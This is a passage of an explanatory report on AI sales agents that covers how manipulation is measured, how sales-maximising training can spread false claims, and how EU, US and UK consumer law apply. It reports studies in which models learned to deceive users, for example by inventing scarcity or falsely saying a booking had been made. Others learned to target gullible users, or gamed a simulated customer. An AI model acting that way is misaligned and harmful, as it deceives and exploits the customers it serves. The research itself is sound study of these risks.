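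People answer narrower questions more consistently. When De Freitas and colleagues had people check whether companion apps responded to a goodbye with emotional manipulation, agreement was at least 0.91 for every app. Sales success is also easier to agree on than manipulation. In *Sell More, Play Less*, automatic scores for whether the customer had committed to buy correlated with human scores at 0.86. A shop that puts both scores on one dashboard will have a much less certain measure of manipulation than of sales.

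The judge's errors matter most when cues are rare. If 50 of 1,000 replies contain a cue, and the judge finds 94% of them but also flags 5% of the clean replies, it will flag 47 replies correctly and about 48 wrongly. The measured rate will be 9.5%, when the true rate is 5%. These errors distort a comparison between two agents less, because the judge makes similar mistakes with both.

Some tests also give the judge the model's private reasoning. *CogManip* (2026) describes 13,000 simulated four-turn dialogues with 13 models, in which judges looked for 15 manipulation strategies in both the replies and the reasoning. For the sofa-bed agent, a line in its reasoning such as "shopper sounds tired, offer the discount now" would help distinguish exploitation from good timing. The absence of such a line is weaker evidence, since models don't always write down what drives their answers.

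### Tests for hidden selling and dark patterns

In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) tried to detect covert selling automatically. They had a language model write 630 conversations, divided equally among chats in which the user asked for a recommendation, chats in which the chatbot introduced a product unasked, and chats with no product. The imagined users ranged from small children to elderly people. For just over half of the conversations, they also told the model to have the chatbot use one of eleven sales tactics, such as flattery or pressure.

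GPT-4 sorted 86.4% of the conversations correctly after seeing one example of each kind, and 65.4% without examples. A much smaller program, trained on part of the dataset, sorted 78.6% correctly. It is about 400 megabytes, so it might run on a customer's phone, and the customer wouldn't have to send private chats to anyone.

These labels show whether the user asked for a recommendation, not whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. The sofa-bed shopper asks for one, so a perfect detector would class the conversation as solicited even if the agent lied about stock. If the agent usefully warned that the shopper needs a mattress protector, the detector would class the warning as unsolicited. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) addresses manipulation more directly, using simulated chats in which the researchers told the chatbot to manipulate, to persuade or simply to help. Some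 chats involve consumer advice. But a chatbot's instructions are an imperfect guide to its behaviour, as the cues from DeepMind's goal-only model show.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of dark patterns, the design tricks that push people into things they didn't intend to do. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke these patterns, which appeared in 48% of replies on average. Rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

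Only one of the benchmark's six categories, brand bias, is close to selling. It covers chatbots that favour their own maker's products, for example when a user asks for the best chatbot. The other categories include flattering a user's false beliefs and posing as a friend. Agreement between model judges and people was among the lowest for brand bias, at 0.44 to 0.49, compared with 0.90 or more for harmful content. The models were also tested without instructions from a shop, so a good score is weak evidence of how the same model would behave as a sales agent.

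*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. It tested nearly 40 models and found average dark-pattern rates of 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. Brand bias in English ranged from 1.4% for Claude Opus 4 to 51.4% for a small Gemma model. A new category covers models that exploit a user's stated ignorance to recommend what benefits the developer or a third party, which happened in 17.8% of cases.

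The drop from 48% to about 28% doesn't show that models have become more honest, because the score of a single model, the openly available Llama 3 70B, also fell, from 61% on the first test to between 30% and 32% on the second. The second test used different prompts, categories and judges, and left out replies in which a model refused to answer. The newest models in the second test date from mid-2025, so neither benchmark covers the models that shops can buy today.

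### What became of the buyer?

An agent can pass every cue audit and still sell people the wrong sofa bed. Returns and complaints are the easiest evidence of this to collect, because shops already record them, but they miss disappointed buyers who keep the product and buyers who never learn that a cheaper model would have done. Tannenbaum found that Javo did not increase returns or complaints, which is better evidence against gross mis-selling than against steering.

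Satisfaction ratings can be a misleading measure of manipulation. In *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues (2026) had one language model sell phones and phone plans to simulated customers in 5,200 dialogues, and a second rate the customers' satisfaction from 1 to 5. Satisfaction was higher when the agent kept making offers after a refusal. The researchers advise sellers that persistence matters, as do the quality and variety of the offers.

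Persistence can be helpful, for example when a customer says "too expensive" and the agent finds a cheaper phone. But no customer in this study paid for a phone or used one, and simulated customers tolerate more than real ones do. Three people rated 104 of the dialogues, and their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.78. The model therefore judged the dialogues much as human readers did, but these ratings don't measure whether a buyer would be glad of the phone a month later.

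The researchers also trained a program to predict satisfaction from counts of offers, acceptances and refusals. It tended to overestimate satisfaction when the agent ignored the customer's constraints and to underestimate it when the agent gave useful guidance without making a sale. A shop that used such a score to reward its agent would reward it too much for ignoring the 600-dollar budget and too little for honestly saying that no sofa bed would fit the room.

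Real people's ratings can miss manipulation too. In DeepMind's policy task, participants rated the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it was told to manipulate and 4.25 when it was given only a goal. They rated the model told to manipulate slightly lower for balance (3.50 against 3.70), so a shop would learn more by asking whether the agent gave a fair picture than whether it was helpful. Asking whether customers noticed any pressure isn't enough either. *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*, by Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi, describes people identifying a manipulative tactic but failing to protect themselves from it.

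A better question is whether buyers would make the same choice again once they know everything relevant, including which model earned the shop more and what the agent left out. This tests directly for regret that buyers might not feel without that information. The test needs a comparison group, because the debriefing in the book experiment made some readers give up their book even when the chatbot hadn't actively promoted it. Buyers may also defend a choice they can no longer undo, so the shop should offer a free exchange and count how many accept.

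Price and fit don't depend on the buyer's mood or pride. If *v* is what a product is worth to the buyer and *p* is its price, the buyer's loss from choosing product *c* instead of the best available product *b* is

$$\text{loss} = (v_b - p_b) - (v_c - p_c)$$

Suppose the shopper values the $580 sofa bed at $700 and the $850 one at $900. Buying the more expensive one leaves them (700 − 580) − (900 − 850) = 70 dollars worse off than buying the cheaper one. They are still $50 better off than with no sofa bed, so they may be satisfied, keep it and never complain.

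The shop can't observe what a product is worth to someone, but it can check whether the purchase met the needs that the buyer stated before the chat, and whether a cheaper product would have met them too. The timing matters because an agent can create a need, such as for a storage drawer, and then satisfy it. The result also depends on which products count as available, since a comparison within one shop's catalogue will miss a better sofa bed across the street.

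### A test for the sofa-bed agent

The shop could put these measures together in one trial, with the rules for scoring and the thresholds for failure written down before it starts. It should assign all visitors at random to one of three groups:

1. No agent.
2. An adviser that uses the same model and catalogue, with instructions to find the best fit for the buyer and no information about profit margins.
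3. The sales agent exactly as the shop means to use it.

Customers in the second group talk to an honest adviser, which DeepMind's experiments lacked, so the shop can separate the effect of good service from the effect of its own sales goal. The shop should not expose real customers to an agent instructed to manipulate them, but it can test such an agent on simulated customers.

The shop can also use simulated customers to run a swap test before launch. It runs the same shopper's script many times, telling the agent in half of the runs that the 850-dollar model earns the shop more profit and in the other half that the 580-dollar model does. The shopper's needs are the same in every run, so if the recommendation changes with which model is more profitable, the agent is steering the shopper.

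For the cue audit, a language model can screen every transcript from the second and third groups. Two people who don't know which group a transcript came from, or whether the customer bought, should check a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies. For selling, DeepMind's eight cues should be extended to include mentioning drawbacks only for low-margin products, not mentioning a suitable cheaper model, and repeating an offer after a clear refusal. Reviewers should save the words that led to each label. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) highlights those words and names a possible hidden incentive, which would make disagreements easier to resolve. Software can check claims about stock, prices and discounts against the shop's records from the time, so reviewers don't need to judge them. Even if reviewers find no cues in 300 random conversations, the true rate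 could be as high as 1%.

| When | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Before any chat | Budget, room size and expected guests, from a random sample of visitors in all three groups |
| At purchase | Product, price, extras, and whether a cheaper model met the stated needs |
| After 30 days | Returns, cancellations and complaints |
| After six months | Whether buyers would choose the same sofa bed again, before and after full disclosure, and how many accept a free exchange |

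Six months gives most buyers time to have guests. A random half of the buyers should get a neutral message instead of the disclosure before the second question, as a control. The shop should also contact some visitors who bought nothing, since good advice may have saved some from a bad purchase and pressure may have driven others away. It should report how many people in each group didn't reply.

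A trial that relied on returns alone would have to be very large. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 4% to 5%, the shop would need about 6,700 buyers in each group, or about 337,000 visitors per group if 2% of them buy. Most furniture shops will never have that many visitors. They can still learn a lot from a few hundred transcripts and follow-up interviews, because false claims and missed cheaper options may be far more common than returns.

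The shop shouldn't average the results into one score, because high satisfaction could then cancel out lies about stock. The sales agent fails if it makes more false claims than the adviser, even if its buyers are happy. It also fails if its buyers more often pay extra for things they didn't need, even if reviewers found no cues.

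## What happens when an AI sales agent is trained to maximise sales?

A company can use sales results to improve an agent as well as to test it. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Choose a target, such as the conversion rate.
2. Collect conversations with real customers, or generate them with simulated ones.
3. Mark the conversations or replies that led to progress towards the target.
4. Train the model to produce more replies like those, or have another model rewrite the agent's prompt to encourage them.
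5. Repeat with the new version of the agent.

An agent trained to maximise sales can learn tactics without being told which to use. For example, it may learn that shoppers buy more when it asks about their staircase first, which helps everyone. But training reinforces whatever tends to come before a sale, and an order doesn't record whether the product suited the buyer.

### How a false claim can spread

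Suppose the sofa-bed agent falsely says "only two left" in 2% of its conversations, perhaps because it learned the phrase from other shops' sales texts. Of the shoppers who hear this, 12% buy, compared with 10% of the others. The shop keeps the conversations that ended in a sale and trains the agent to imitate them. If *p* is the share of conversations that contain the claim, and the agent reproduces its training data exactly, the share after one round of training is

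$$p' = \frac{0.12\,p}{0.12\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

The share rises to 2.4% after one round, 11% after ten and 44% after twenty. Over those twenty rounds, the conversion rate rises from 10.0% to 10.9%, so the shop's manager sees only a modest improvement. Nobody asked the agent to lie, but under the definitions of manipulation that don't require intent, it now manipulates almost half of its customers.

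Real training is less predictable, partly because a true statement, such as "this one fits your staircase", might sell better than the lie and replace it. In 1,000 conversations, only about 20 would contain the claim and two or three of those would end in a sale. With so few sales, a tactic can spread or die out by chance, whether or not it works.

### Baidu's self-rewriting prompt

Li and colleagues at Baidu built a loop of this kind using their simulated customers. After each batch of conversations, a language model labels the customers' attitudes, scores the conversations and rewrites the agent's sales instructions. The model is instructed to keep strategies that worked, identify why others failed and base every strategy on the product information. The loop stops when the share of customers who accept the offer reaches a target and their attitudes vary enough, or after a fixed number of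 rounds. Accuracy counts towards one of the scores, but it isn't a condition for stopping. Li and colleagues avoid setting the target very high, because a conversation may go off course if the agent completely overwhelms the customer.

After two rewrites, the success rate with simulated customers rose from 32.5% to 45% for cars, from 12.5% to 25% for insurance and from 17.5% to 22.5% for finance. All six figures are multiples of 2.5%, so each may come from as few as 40 conversations. If so, even the doubling for insurance could be due to chance.

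Li and colleagues also used simulated conversations to train a voice model for real insurance calls. On a dataset of 30,000 samples, the conversion rate was 2.24%, compared with 1.83% for the older system. If each system made half of the calls, this difference of 0.41 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is probably real. But the new model produced speech directly, while the older system used a separate program to turn written replies into speech. The new model's calls also lasted longer, averaging 2.06 turns instead of 1.54. Most customers evidently hung up almost at once with either system, and a more natural voice could have kept some of them on the line even if the new model was no better at selling.

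Training on the simulated insurance conversations also made three small models better at soliciting donations. Li and colleagues tested them on Make Me Pay, in which a model tries to talk a user into donating money. Success rose from 14% to 30% for Mistral-7B, from 18% to 30% for Baidu's ERNIE-Lite and from 40% to 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training an agent to sell one product may therefore make it better at getting money out of people generally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on persuasion and did not fully assess accuracy or ethics, so their results can't show whether the additional insurance buyers got policies that suited them.

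### What constraints cost Javo

Tannenbaum first trained Javo to imitate sellers' replies, then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies so that it favours the kind marked as better. The two replies in each of the 190,000 pairs came from similar points in different conversations. The better reply was followed by progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the worse one by a stall or the customer's exit. Matching the situations makes the comparison fairer, but if a customer had already decided to buy, almost any reply would look effective.

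Another 34,000 examples taught Javo its constraints: to offer no discounts outside the shop's policy, make no claims that the catalogue doesn't support, admit to being an AI when asked, and pass customers to a human on request. Tannenbaum tested versions of Javo that lacked some parts of the training to find out what each part did.

| Version | Selling score out of 10 | Shop-policy tasks passed |
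|---|---|---|
| Model before sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Imitation only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

The selling score comes from SalesLLM's English test with simulated customers, and the policy score from a test of whether an agent follows a shop's rules while using the shop's software. Sales training without the constraint examples left the model worse at following policy than it was at the start. Adding them lowered the selling score by 0.12 points, which is less than a tenth of the total gain and within the margin of error. If the imitation-only version also lacked constraint examples, preference optimisation caused the policy score to fall from 70% to 58%.

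The live trial is also somewhat reassuring. Auditors who didn't know which agent had written the messages found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. They found false scarcity, false urgency and invented popularity in 0.01% and 0.05% respectively. In the sample of about 2,000 conversations per agent, that is roughly one message from Javo and three from the GPT-5.2 agent, so this difference could be chance.

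However, the audit had no category for warning customers only about low-margin products, or for failing to mention a cheaper product that would meet the customer's needs. Tannenbaum also finished training Javo before the trial and left it unchanged for five months. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if a shop kept retraining it on its own sales, since a rare tactic would have many more chances to spread.

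### Does better selling bring more false claims?

Several research teams have measured sales and honesty before and after training, all with simulated customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, 20 simulated customers chose between two pitches, and the model learned from the pitch most of them preferred. In the version shown below, it also learned to predict the customers' comments.

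In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance trained agents to telephone potential car buyers. A call succeeded if the customer agreed to be added as a contact on the messaging app WeChat. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from the Chinese company Meituan to train a sales agent, and deducted points for false promises and prohibited terms.

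| Model | What the training rewarded | Sales measure, before and after | Honesty measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou, Qwen3-8B | Customers' preference | 50% to 50.5% of comparisons won | Misrepresentation in 0.9% to 1.3% of pitches |
| El and Zou, Llama 3.1 8B | Customers' preference | 50% to 55.9% of comparisons won | Misrepresentation in 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Mainly getting the contact | 4.8% to 53.4% of customers agreed at least once in three calls | Hallucination rate 10.3% to 28.6% |
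| Wang and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | Mainly getting the contact | 62.8% to 89.6% of customers agreed at least once in three calls | Hallucination rate 2.5% to 8.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Conversion minus penalties for violations | 22.2% to 24.4% conversion | Compliance score 59.1 to 66.7 (higher is better) |

False claims increased in every case where training mainly rewarded success, and compliance improved where violations were penalised. Javo's results with and without constraint examples fit this pattern. But the increases vary greatly in size, and some are weak evidence.

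El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. They count a sale when the trained model's pitch beats the untrained model's. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about three more in 1,024. A language model checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks it found the same number of misleading pitches before and after training. One misleading pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

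When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by details such as age and income, Llama's misrepresentation rose more clearly, from 2.4% to 3.6%. Qwen won 57.8% of comparisons in that version with almost no increase in misrepresentation, so a model can learn to sell better without becoming noticeably less honest.

Real people were asked which text would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. They didn't buy or receive the product, so they couldn't be disappointed to find that a feature such as the silicone case was invented. El and Zou suggest that real customers might use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

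The ByteDance increases are much larger, though the hallucination rate measures whether the agent's claims match the customer's registration details, not whether it describes the car truthfully. Without sales training, GLM-5.2, an ordinary large model, persuaded 85.4% of customers with a hallucination rate of only 3.8%, so selling well doesn't require so many false claims. Accuracy may have fallen simply because the training gave it little weight, as in the political experiments where more persuasive models became less accurate.

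Wang and colleagues also found that agents learn the quirks of a fixed simulated customer, so they trained the customer model alongside the agent, with a separate reward for each. When the two models shared a reward instead, they learned behaviours that raised it without increasing genuine success. Only 38.0% of new simulated customers then agreed to the contact, and the hallucination rate was 23.9%.

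A penalty covers only what its designers thought to include. Yang and colleagues count a fall in their agent's "identity detection rate" from 10.6% to 6.1% as an improvement. The rate presumably measures how often customers realise that they are talking to a machine, and customers who would want to know that might not consider the fall an improvement. Although conversion rose by about a tenth, the agent's positive attitude transfer rate barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.6%.

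### A good match at a worse price

An agent trained to earn more can also become better at matching products to buyers. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller practised on simulated buyers that did not change during training. It learned to capture more of the available surplus and to allocate products more accurately. Both gains extended to products it had not seen in training.

Suppose the right sofa bed is worth 700 dollars to the shopper and costs the shop 400. Selling it creates a surplus of 300 dollars, and the price determines how the shop and the shopper split it. At 580 dollars, the shop gains 180 and the shopper 120. An agent that could negotiate might learn to charge 680, which leaves the shopper only 20 dollars better off. An audit of whether products suited their buyers would not detect this, because the sofa bed is the same.

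Sales pressure doesn't necessarily make an AI agent better at matching products to customers. In Tannenbaum's small test with fictional customers, the model proposed a concrete next step in two of five answers without sales instructions and in all five with them, but it clearly recommended the right product in three cases either way.

A company can also train a sales agent to imitate expert sellers instead of rewarding it for sales, though the agent will copy their bad habits too. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a telephone sales model to produce replies like those of expert sellers, along with reasoning that would justify them. GPT-4 rated the trained model's factual correctness higher than the original model's in all six skills tested, for example 7.87 against 6.44 out of 10 for analysing a customer's business. The trained model could also draw on a library of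 proven sales scripts, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

### Learning whom to manipulate

An AI sales agent can have a low average rate of false claims and still mislead certain customers. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The process was similar to training an agent to maximise sales, except that the target was user approval.

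The task closest to selling was booking tickets. The booking software failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give the assistant bad ratings when it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

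In another task, users asked the model for advice about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the background descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the model. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others suitable advice. It still learned to single them out when the descriptions didn't reveal their gullibility. In standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model did no worse than before training.

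Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, and tested no real people. Their experiments therefore show that this kind of targeting can develop, but not how often it would in a shop. Shoppers do give a sales agent plenty of clues that they might be susceptible, such as saying that they are exhausted or have never bought furniture before. If 2% of customers were susceptible, a random sample of 300 transcripts would include only about six of them, so auditors would have to look for such customers specifically. The shop could not solve the problem by rewarding satisfaction instead of sales, because approval was what the models in these experiments had learned to obtain.

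### Do customers punish bad selling?

Sellers have their own reasons not to mislead people, because customers can return products, complain, write bad reviews or shop elsewhere next time. Javo's trial partly supports this, since sales rose without any increase in returns or complaints. Its constraints also seem to have cost very little, so a shop that cares about its reputation has little to gain from leaving them out.

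But Javo had both constraint training and a filter on its offers, so the trial doesn't show whether customers would have punished an agent without them. Returns may be a weak deterrent. Suppose 4% of the sofa-bed shop's honestly advised buyers return the product. For every 100 shoppers, honest selling leads to 10 × 0.96 = 9.6 lasting sales. The false claim about stock leads to 12 sales, so it still produces more lasting sales unless at least a fifth of those buyers return the sofa bed. Most people who bought in a hurry will probably keep a sofa bed that they like well enough.

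The risk of losing repeat customers can be a much stronger deterrent. If the shop earns 100 dollars on each sale, the lie brings in an extra 200 dollars per 100 shoppers. At a cosmetics shop with similar figures, a regular customer might be worth another 500 dollars in future profit, so losing just one would wipe out the gain. Someone who buys a sofa bed every ten years might be worth only 20 dollars in future profit. Ten of the twelve buyers would then have to find out about the lie and stay away to cancel the gain.

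Buyers also have to discover that something was wrong. They can tell within days that a sofa bed is too wide, but they will rarely learn how many were in stock. Someone who buys insurance may not find out what the policy excludes until they make a claim years later. Reviews don't help much, because the reviewers don't know either. And the business that trains the agent may not be the one that loses the customer. A telephone sales firm that is paid for each new contact has little to lose if a car turns out to be a bad buy.

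An honest shop can win customers from a dishonest one if shoppers can check what they are told. If they can't, a shop that refuses to lie about its stock makes two fewer sales per 100 shoppers than a rival that lies. Competition then pushes shops to lie, which is the race to the bottom that El and Zou fear.

Even when customers punish a shop, the loss may come too late to affect the training. Tannenbaum acknowledges that the five-month trial was too short to measure repeat purchases or brand damage. In the example of the false claim, a shop that retrained its agent every week would reach twenty rounds in that time. The agent would by then be lying in 44% of its conversations, and few of the buyers would have needed more furniture.

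Javo's constraints cost little, but others that protect buyers may cost more. A rule against unauthorised discounts also protects the shop's profits, but requiring the agent to mention the 580-dollar sofa bed whenever it would meet the buyer's needs could lose the shop many sales of the 850-dollar one. None of these experiments measured that loss.

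## What does consumer law forbid and require?

It is illegal in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom for an AI sales agent to lie about whether a product is in stock, even if nobody told it to. The law is much less clear about an agent that says only true things but selects them to suit the seller. Most of the relevant rules are older than large language models and apply to both human and automated sellers.

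A seller is generally responsible for what its AI agent says. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal disagreed. The CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, takes the same view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It says a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

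### Misleading and aggressive selling in the EU

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), still in force, applies to almost everything a business does to promote or sell a product to consumers. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it both falls short of the care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader and impairs their ability to make an informed decision enough that they are likely to decide differently. More specific rules cover misleading and aggressive practices.

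A seller misleads customers by giving them false information, or by presenting correct information in a way that is likely to deceive them. The rule covers a product's features, price and availability, and the seller's motives. If the sofa-bed shopper asks whether the shop earns more on the 850-dollar model, the agent can probably decline to answer, but it can't falsely say no.

A seller can also mislead by leaving out or obscuring information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. When a seller offers a product at a price, this information includes the main characteristics and the total price, but not the seller's profit. Online marketplaces must also tell shoppers the main criteria they use to rank offers, according to EUmonitor. That rule covers sites where shoppers search offers from several sellers, so it doesn't apply to a shop that ranks its own sofa beds.

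Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a customer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone. A furniture shop's agent has little power over a shopper who can close the chat, but an insurer's agent may have more over a customer waiting on a claim.

The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Sellers can't rush customers by falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, or tell them that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The list also includes search results that conceal paid placement. A chatbot that answers a request for product suggestions with undisclosed paid recommendations probably falls under this rule or the general rules on hidden advertising.

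For practices not on the list, courts consider the effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This test isn't statistical, so a court doesn't have to find a practice misleading even if most people in an experiment failed to notice it. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, which makes such experiments more useful as evidence.

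If a seller could foresee that a practice is likely to affect only a group that is especially susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts instead consider its effect on an average member of that group. Even that standard may not suit an agent that adapts to each customer. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the average consumer's perspective may be little help when an AI system personalises its messages.

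The directive allows ordinary marketing, such as product placement, brand building and incentives, as long as customers can still make an informed decision.

### The American and British versions

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

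The FTC distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. If the agent calls a sofa bed ideal for guests but leaves out that its frame can't support two adults, it has told a half-truth, which is deceptive. If it never mentions the 580-dollar model, that is a pure omission, because leaving the model out doesn't make anything the agent said misleading. The FTC generally considers whether a pure omission is unfair, not whether it is deceptive.

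A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can be a substantial injury. If 10,000 shoppers each end up 70 dollars worse off, like the sofa-bed shopper in the earlier example, the total is 700,000 dollars. But the shop would argue that the shoppers could easily have avoided the loss by looking at the other sofa beds on its site.

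A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers under section 5 alone, so its specific rules matter more. Its 2024 rule on fake reviews bans reviews and testimonials attributed to people who don't exist, including those written by AI. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from sellers who knowingly break the rule. An agent that quotes an invented customer praising the mattress could break it, while a vague claim that "customers love it" is more likely to fall under section 5's general ban on deception.

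In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold conversational AI for making sales calls. The FTC alleged that Air AI had misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about what the software could do and how much they could earn with it. The alleged victims were the software's buyers, not the people it called.

The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps much of the EU approach, including the rules on misleading acts, omissions and aggressive practices. These rules took effect in April 2025. The British definition of a vulnerable consumer is broader than the EU's and includes people made vulnerable by their circumstances. The law firm Ashurst explains in *Free agent?* that enforcement is simpler because the regulator can itself impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

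The CMA advises businesses to test AI agents before launch, have experienced people review the agents' conversations regularly, and correct faults quickly. Businesses should also make sure that agents don't mislead customers by leaving out information. Under the guidance, AI services that compare deals from different suppliers should disclose how much of the market they searched, how they rank the results, and any links with suppliers. According to *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm RPC, the guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows what the regulator expects.

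### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation by AI

The EU's AI Act has a separate ban on certain manipulative uses of AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This can include both the vendor of a sales agent and the shop.
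2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission interprets these conditions in the non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to FPF, the guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

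Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. The law firm Freshfields cites the guidelines' example of a deceptive technique, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative. The ban does not cover emotional appeals if the system is transparent and its information is accurate.

The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully". An agent that learned pressure tactics from its own sales could break it. The company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken appropriate precautions. The guidelines also exempt misleading answers caused by hallucination, if the provider has warned users that this can happen. But such a warning may not excuse a shop's false claim about stock under the consumer directive.

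Few shopping conversations are likely to meet the condition of significant harm. The harm can be financial, physical or psychological, and whether it is significant depends partly on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. But FPF also says that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. A 70-dollar loss on a sofa bed probably isn't significant, even if thousands of buyers suffer it. A chatbot that manipulates people into putting their savings into a bad investment is much more likely to meet the condition.

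Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only where there is a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The guidelines' examples include a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products, and a system that targets poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans.

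The European Parliament's 2023 draft of this ban also mentioned known or predicted personality traits. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* for extending it to all psychological traits, including suggestibility, but the final version dropped personality from the list. An agent that seeks out gullible customers, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, would therefore have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) or the consumer directive, which mentions credulity.

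Franklin and colleagues also argued that the law should cover changes in people's preferences, since a system could alter what people want long before they act on it. The final ban still concerns behaviour, although the guidelines state that subliminal techniques can work by shaping values and opinions.

### Does the agent have to say that it is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide conversational AI to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. People must learn this by the time of their first interaction, unless it is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave companies more time to mark AI-generated content, but it did not postpone this duty.

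A chat window headed "AI shopping assistant" should satisfy this duty, but a phone agent that sounds human needs to tell the customer it is an AI. Companies must also tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data, such as their voice. This rule may cover a phone agent that detects hesitation in a customer's voice, but it does not cover a chat agent that infers tiredness from typed words.

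British law has no general duty to disclose an AI agent. The CMA tells businesses to disclose one if knowing about it might affect people's decisions. That knowledge did affect decisions in the loan experiment by Luo and colleagues. A seller that hides its AI because disclosure would reduce sales has good reason to believe the information is material.

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in 2019, bans using a bot to sell something online only if the seller intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. A sofa-bed agent that calls itself Emma and gives only accurate information probably doesn't break this law. A seller that discloses the bot isn't liable under it.

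Some newer state laws don't require proof of intent. A 2025 Maine law bans using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it isn't. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and it sets stricter duties for some licensed professions. It also bars businesses from defending themselves against a consumer-protection claim by saying that the AI made the statement.

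American rules on sales calls emphasise consent, but a customer can consent to a call without knowing whose interests the agent serves. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. FCC rules require a seller to have a customer's prior written consent before making a sales call with such a voice. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, however, courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of that law. People can sue for 500 dollars per unlawful call, or up to 1,500 dollars if the violation was deliberate, so an automated campaign can become very expensive.

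None of these duties to disclose an AI requires the agent to say which products earn the seller more.

### The five sofa-bed cases under the law

We can test the earlier ways of selling the 850-dollar sofa bed against these rules. No court has decided these exact cases, so our conclusions are inferences.

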